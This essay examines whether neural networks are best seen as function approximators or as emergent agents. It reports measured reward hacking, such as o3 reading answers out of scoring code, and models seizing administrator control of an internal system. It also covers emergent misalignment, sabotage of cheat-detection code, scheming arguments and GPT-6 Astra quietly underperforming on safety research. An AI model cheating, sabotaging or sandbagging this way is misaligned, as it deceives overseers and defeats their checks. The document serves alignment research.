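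Davis answered that he wouldn't have expected Gwern, who knew the textbook material, to get anything out of the post. He wrote that graduate students who know the mathematics might well need to think more about what its power implies for humanity, but that he was badly placed to help them. This explains his emphasis but doesn't answer the charge, which is about what follows from the label. The charge is fair against his reply to the acquaintance who asked why good generalization should continue, because that reply relied entirely on the label. It doesn't apply to the bank-account example, where Davis explained step by step how a function approximator could do serious harm.

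As a test, another commenter proposed replacing every "AI" or "neural network" with Davis's long phrase in essays that predict goal-directed AI, including Gwern's on why tools become agents. The commenter expected the arguments to make just as much sense as before.

Some dangers remain plausible when they are restated in terms of function approximation. "Companies will connect function approximators to tools and let them act alone, because that is more profitable" is as plausible as the original wording, and it describes Davis's own default guess. Other arguments become weaker. "We trained the animal to obey, so it will turn on us once it is strong enough" loses most of its force when "function" replaces "animal", because the comparison to an animal was the reason to expect it to turn on us. "We fitted the function with a reward, so the function wants reward" sounds odd, which is a useful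 warning that a premise is missing. But a claim can sound odd and still be true. Networks that plan in Sokoban do exist, although describing them in Davis's terms sounds just as odd.

One defence of Yudkowsky is that he reasons backwards from what a superintelligence must do. That argument doesn't rely on claims about neural networks, so it doesn't need to assume an inner agent. A system that has to steer the world towards an outcome must have some part that selects actions by their consequences, whether programmers wrote that part or the network learned it. Davis's distinction then matters much more for where to put safeguards than for whether the system is dangerous.

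To test how much useful work a system can do without an inner agent, one commenter suggested picking a function whose answers would let someone save the world and asking whether it must contain an agent. A function that maps a protein's sequence to its shape is valuable and seems to need no goals. But a function that maps a description of a war to a plan for ending it has to account for how people would respond to each step, and it is hard to see how anything could do that well without comparing plans. The safer functions may not be the ones that decide the outcome in a competitive world.

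### Current agents combine both accounts

The commenter who found the label unhelpful for elaborate systems mostly meant networks that collect their own data or learn from other models' judgements. Agents built on language models are a clearer example. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, distinguishes the language model, which takes in text and returns text and "never acts on its own", from the harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no such request. Gui uses the word "agent" only for the model and harness together.

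OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, which, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), run on its GPT-6 Astra model. On the surface, this fits Davis's prediction that people would deliberately build agents with a function approximator as the critical part.

Gui's loop is less like AlphaZero than it looks. AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search and could read how it compared moves, whereas Gui's loop contains no search. Any planning happens in the text the model writes and in the computation behind that text. OpenAI states that reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. People deliberately assembled the agent, but training produced the part that plans, so Davis's two threat models describe two aspects of the same product.

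His advice to look at the training data is also harder to follow in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data by acting and produces far more than people can read. Rogero (2026) describes an extreme case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for Yudkowsky's institute MIRI. For over two months, models that OpenAI was training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI did not find out until the system crashed in July 2026.

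### What measured cheating supports

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, and it is the closest measured counterpart to the bank-account fraud. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found many cases in OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3's program traced its way into the scoring code, took the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function in those tasks. On one of them, it happened in every run.

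Ignorance of what the user wanted does not explain this. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On another task, METR varied the instructions and ran each version 20 times. In Rogero's copy of the results, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when METR added "Please do not cheat". Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

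Models continued to cheat after o3. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in 50% of attempts. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR gave o3 no reward for its scores. METR inferred that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. Outsiders cannot check that directly, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings that allowed a high score by unintended means. In one, a file that should have contained an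 article was empty, and the model could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. In every pair, the later model used such means more often, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings, which resemble the tasks the developers had trained on, and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

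These measurements mainly support Davis's preferred threat model. Developers chose scores that models could earn by cheating, training strengthened whatever behaviour scored well, and the networks generalized to similar tasks much as a function fitted to those examples might. Gui likewise calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. If that is right, better scoring should help, and there is some sign that it does. OpenAI credits changes in its training data and grading for GPT-6 Astra's better alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

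One result fits the emergent account better. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested cases where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training progressed. Separate tricks for separate tasks would not obviously produce that pattern. It looks more as if the network had learned a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it. That would be a learned goal in a fairly ordinary sense, even though nobody wrote it into the harness.

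## Can the training data tell us how a network will behave in new situations?

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis wrote that "the model is the dataset", arguing that a loss function implies nothing without examples. By 2025 he was also using the slogan to make predictions. He wrote that people can get a good idea of what a network will do by looking at its training data, and that current language models seem fairly safe for much the same reason that internet text is safe.

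The slogan is false if taken literally, because different rules can fit the same data and give different outputs for new inputs, as 2x and 2x² did earlier. We therefore also need to know which rule training will produce. Davis says that, to a first approximation, it is the simplest rule that fits the data.

### Where a preference for simplicity could come from

A network with ten parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 1,024 possible settings. If one function needs particular values for only three parameters, the other seven can be anything, so 128 settings compute it. If a more complicated function needs particular values for eight parameters, only four settings compute it. A random setting is therefore 32 times as likely to give the simpler function, even without an explicit preference for simplicity. Davis argued that in real networks, too, simple functions occupy large regions of parameter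 space, which gradient descent easily finds.

In lecture slides, Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, asks why networks choose solutions that work when polynomials often do not, and calls this the "central theoretical conundrum" of the field (Louis 2025). Louis, Chris Mingard and two colleagues tested the explanation that networks prefer simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated how often random parameters produce functions of different complexity, and combined this with how well such functions fit the training data. The result accurately predicted what gradient descent found. When they chose starting weights that weakened the preference for simple functions, networks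 generalized worse on simple targets.

This is good evidence that the bias exists and matters, though these functions are tiny compared with a language model. It is not evidence that the simplest function is the one people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how the bias could favour a bad solution. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Suppose u is a simple solution that behaves badly in new situations, and v is a more complex one that behaves as intended. The log odds of u over v are roughly

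n · [ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] · log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. If u's loss is 0.01 higher but its λ is 10 lower, then at 1,000 examples the log odds are −10 + 69 = 59, strongly in favour of u. At 20,000 examples they are −200 + 99 = −101, strongly in favour of v. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples.

If the two solutions have equal loss, the first term is zero and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for u. To change that, engineers would need examples on which the two solutions behave differently. The formula describes Bayesian learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat its application to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

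### Parity and proteins

In the longest technical comment under Davis's post, the commenter objected to the word "simple", arguing that nobody has a definition of simplicity that explains both what networks learn and what they fail to learn. The commenter offered two problems as a test.

One problem is sparse parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if a few hidden positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 9, the string 101000001 has three 1s there, so the answer is 1. In the noisy version, a small share of the answers are wrong. The rule is very short, yet the commenter said networks fail to learn it. The other problem is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Scientists looked for regularities for decades without finding a short rule, but networks learned to predict shapes well.

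With 3 relevant positions among 50, there are 19,600 candidate sets. Each noise-free example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples will usually leave only the right set. With 10 relevant positions there are about 10 billion candidates, and 40 examples are usually enough. Finding the right set is hard because even a guess with nine of the ten positions right matches the answers only half the time, the same as a coin toss. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and almost none are available here.

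The commenter wrote that noisy sparse parity is believed to require exponential computation, and that networks need exponential size to learn it. Both claims are too strong when the number of relevant positions is small and fixed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues successfully trained several kinds of network on the case with 3 relevant positions among 50. In their smaller experiments, even networks with a single layer of ten units succeeded. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string length n, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant positions k. If the number of steps were exactly n^k, 3 positions among 50 would take 125,000 steps and 10 would take about 10^17. The number of steps becomes exponential in n only if k grows with n.

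Barak and colleagues also found that the error stayed flat for most of training and then fell suddenly. The weights on the relevant positions had been growing all along, but anyone watching only the error would have seen no progress and might have stopped the training.

The commenter's question still applies after these corrections, because parity with 10 positions among 50 has a short rule, and gradient descent is very unlikely to find it. Without noise, each example gives an equation about which positions matter, and a computer can solve 50 independent equations almost instantly. *The subset parity learning problem*, an Alignment Forum essay, uses parity to show that some problems have efficient algorithms that learning by gradient descent cannot carry out.

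One respondent suggested that parity is harder than it sounds, because a single wrong bit inverts the answer, and that protein folding must be easier than it sounds, or evolution could not have solved it. The respondent added that a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to find among all the others. That seems right, but it replaces "simple" with "easy for gradient descent to find". If researchers can tell what is easy to find only by training a network and looking, they can't use the explanation to predict anything. The commenter warned that if a model one day took actions that killed everyone, the theory's supporters could only conclude "so power-seeking was simpler after all".

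The commenter had also claimed that no rigorous analysis from first principles had ever computed any aspect of a deep learning model beyond toy settings. Another reader called this false and cited *Tensor Programs V*, which derives a way to scale a network so that the best training settings stay nearly the same as it grows. *Tensor Programs V* tuned settings such as the step size on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model outperformed the published results, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it. The commenter replied that such derivations rest on assumptions that can fail during training, so somebody still has to check them in practice. The example refutes the commenter's original claim, but it predicts which settings will make training work well, not what the trained model will do in an unfamiliar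 situation.

### Programs instead of curves

In the 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman argues that deep learning behaves like a search through possible programs with a preference for simple ones. He thinks "function approximation" leaves out why deep learning works when most ways of fitting functions do not, though he grants that the description isn't false, since every program is a function.

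His evidence comes from looking inside networks. Image classifiers combine edge detectors into shape detectors, and shape detectors into object detectors. A small transformer trained to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, learned to use something like rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

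If Furman is right, generalization is poorly described as filling the gaps between known examples. A network that has learned to add by rotation gets every sum right, including sums far from any in its training data, but a network that has learned a slightly different program could match the same examples and get every other sum wrong. The data would still matter a great deal, but someone predicting behaviour would have to work out which program a network is likely to learn from them. Furman presents this as a hypothesis and says it still needs a formal statement.

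### The 2025 exchange about counting

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue to a general audience that AI is extremely dangerous. Soares announced the book on LessWrong on 14 May 2025 under his username (So8res (2025), in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*), and it went on sale on 16 September. In later comments, Davis criticized the way its supporters explained the danger, particularly in the essay *Deadly By Default*.

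The essay uses a drawing in which a teal shape stands for what training tests and a black shape stands for the resulting AI. Many different black shapes pass the same test, and most of them look nothing like what the programmers intended. The book's website makes a similar argument. Davis called this a counting argument because it concludes that a bad outcome is likely from the premise that many more bad outcomes than good ones fit the training data.

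He objected that counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its probability of landing heads is close to 0.6. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had made a related objection in 2024, that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. Critics answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Counting functions does predict overfitting, but counting parameter settings favours simple functions, as in the ten-parameter example.

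Davis also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to run right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training levels largely fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data, but the network learned none of them. This result supports the slogan, because anyone looking at the original levels could have noticed that they didn't distinguish "go right" from "get the coin".

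The larger disagreement was about whether training is regular or chaotic. The book suggests that an AI's preferences might differ from one training run to the next. Davis replied by citing two findings. Draxler and colleagues (2018) showed that a path of low-loss parameter settings connects the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that separately trained networks represent inputs so similarly that researchers can join parts of different networks without further training.

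Both findings make wild variation less likely, but neither measures behaviour in new situations. McCoy, Min and Linzen measured it in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained the same language model 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. On ordinary test questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the training data did not determine how a model would handle them.

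Davis's opponents mostly accepted the simplicity bias but denied that it helps much. *Deadly By Default* treated it as a reason for marginal hope, but said the only sane starting assumption is that nobody knows how to choose the right data. A MIRI employee added that the simplest function fitting the data might look very strange to people. Davis agreed that this can happen and mentioned a study of image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered images too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake each one for a different object, and labelled each image as that object. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still recognized about 63% of ordinary images, with ten classes to choose from, by relying on patterns in the data that nobody could have found by looking.

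Davis called the situation "objectively terrifying", thought it quite probable that everyone dies, and had given $1,000 to MIRI. But he objected that the counting argument proves too much. If training were as unpredictable as the drawing suggests, speech synthesis would not work, and chatbots would not follow instructions in languages that their instruction training barely covered. He also limited the slogan, writing that nobody can just look at the data and feel confident once AIs train other AIs on data that they generate too fast for humans to monitor. The MIRI employee asked whether that wasn't what most AI companies plan to do. The question is fair, because Davis's reassurance covers the systems that his opponents worry about least.

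### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A program that leaves its goal blank and uses whatever happens to be in memory is simpler than one that specifies a particular goal, because "the goal is" is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". Almost anything the program might find in memory would be something other than helpfulness, so a preference for simplicity could favour a random goal.

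Byrnes also questioned Davis's phrase about the simplest goal compatible with the training problems. He said that every goal is compatible with them if the AI is capable enough. An AI that wanted to turn everything black would do best by scheming, which means giving the right answers in training and waiting until it could act freely. A schemer and an honest system would give identical answers to every training example, so no one could use the data to tell them apart.

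Byrnes did not think the argument applied to simple game-playing networks, and he doubted it was a good way to think about the best language models of the time. He also granted that scheming takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A bias towards programs that run quickly would therefore count against schemers, though a bias towards short programs would not. Byrnes thought this evidence against scheming might be negligible.

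Davis conceded that he had been assuming networks favour fast programs and should have said so. He said he needed to think more about deceptive behaviour that might already be possible before the argument starts. He did not accept that the drawing was a good explanation.

Byrnes's argument is much better than the one about shapes, but it assumes an AI that can already scheme. Gradient descent changes one network in small steps rather than choosing among fully trained networks, so a network that learned to be helpful before it could plan might stay helpful after it learns to plan. Neither counting arguments nor simplicity arguments settle whether it would.

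### Three results that surprised people

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were malicious, such as praise for AIs enslaving humans, while the original model gave no malicious answers. The effect disappeared when they trained on similarly insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

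The result has a reasonable explanation in hindsight. In human writing, someone who secretly plants security holes is usually malicious in other ways, so imitating a malicious character is a simple change that fits all 6,000 examples. But few people would have predicted the result. Before publication, the team asked researchers to rate a list of possible results that included the real ones. According to Owain Evans, who led the work, the researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

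Anthropic later studied a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to help write code for detecting such cheating. It also reasoned about faking good behaviour in half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were.

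Betley's result had made the direction of this effect fairly predictable, though not its size. MacDiarmid and colleagues also guessed at a remedy, changing one line in the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This supports Davis's view that people can control a network by changing its data. It also means that reading only the model's answers would not be enough to predict its wider behaviour, since nearly identical cheating had very different effects depending on whether the instructions permitted it.

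OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is harder to reconcile with the slogan. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. For tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right.

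We would be guessing after the fact if we said that training Astra to care about ethics taught it to resist work that seemed harmful. Engineers say that anyone surprised by a network has not looked closely enough at its training data, but that doesn't help here, because people can say it after any surprise. OpenAI had the training data and found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause.
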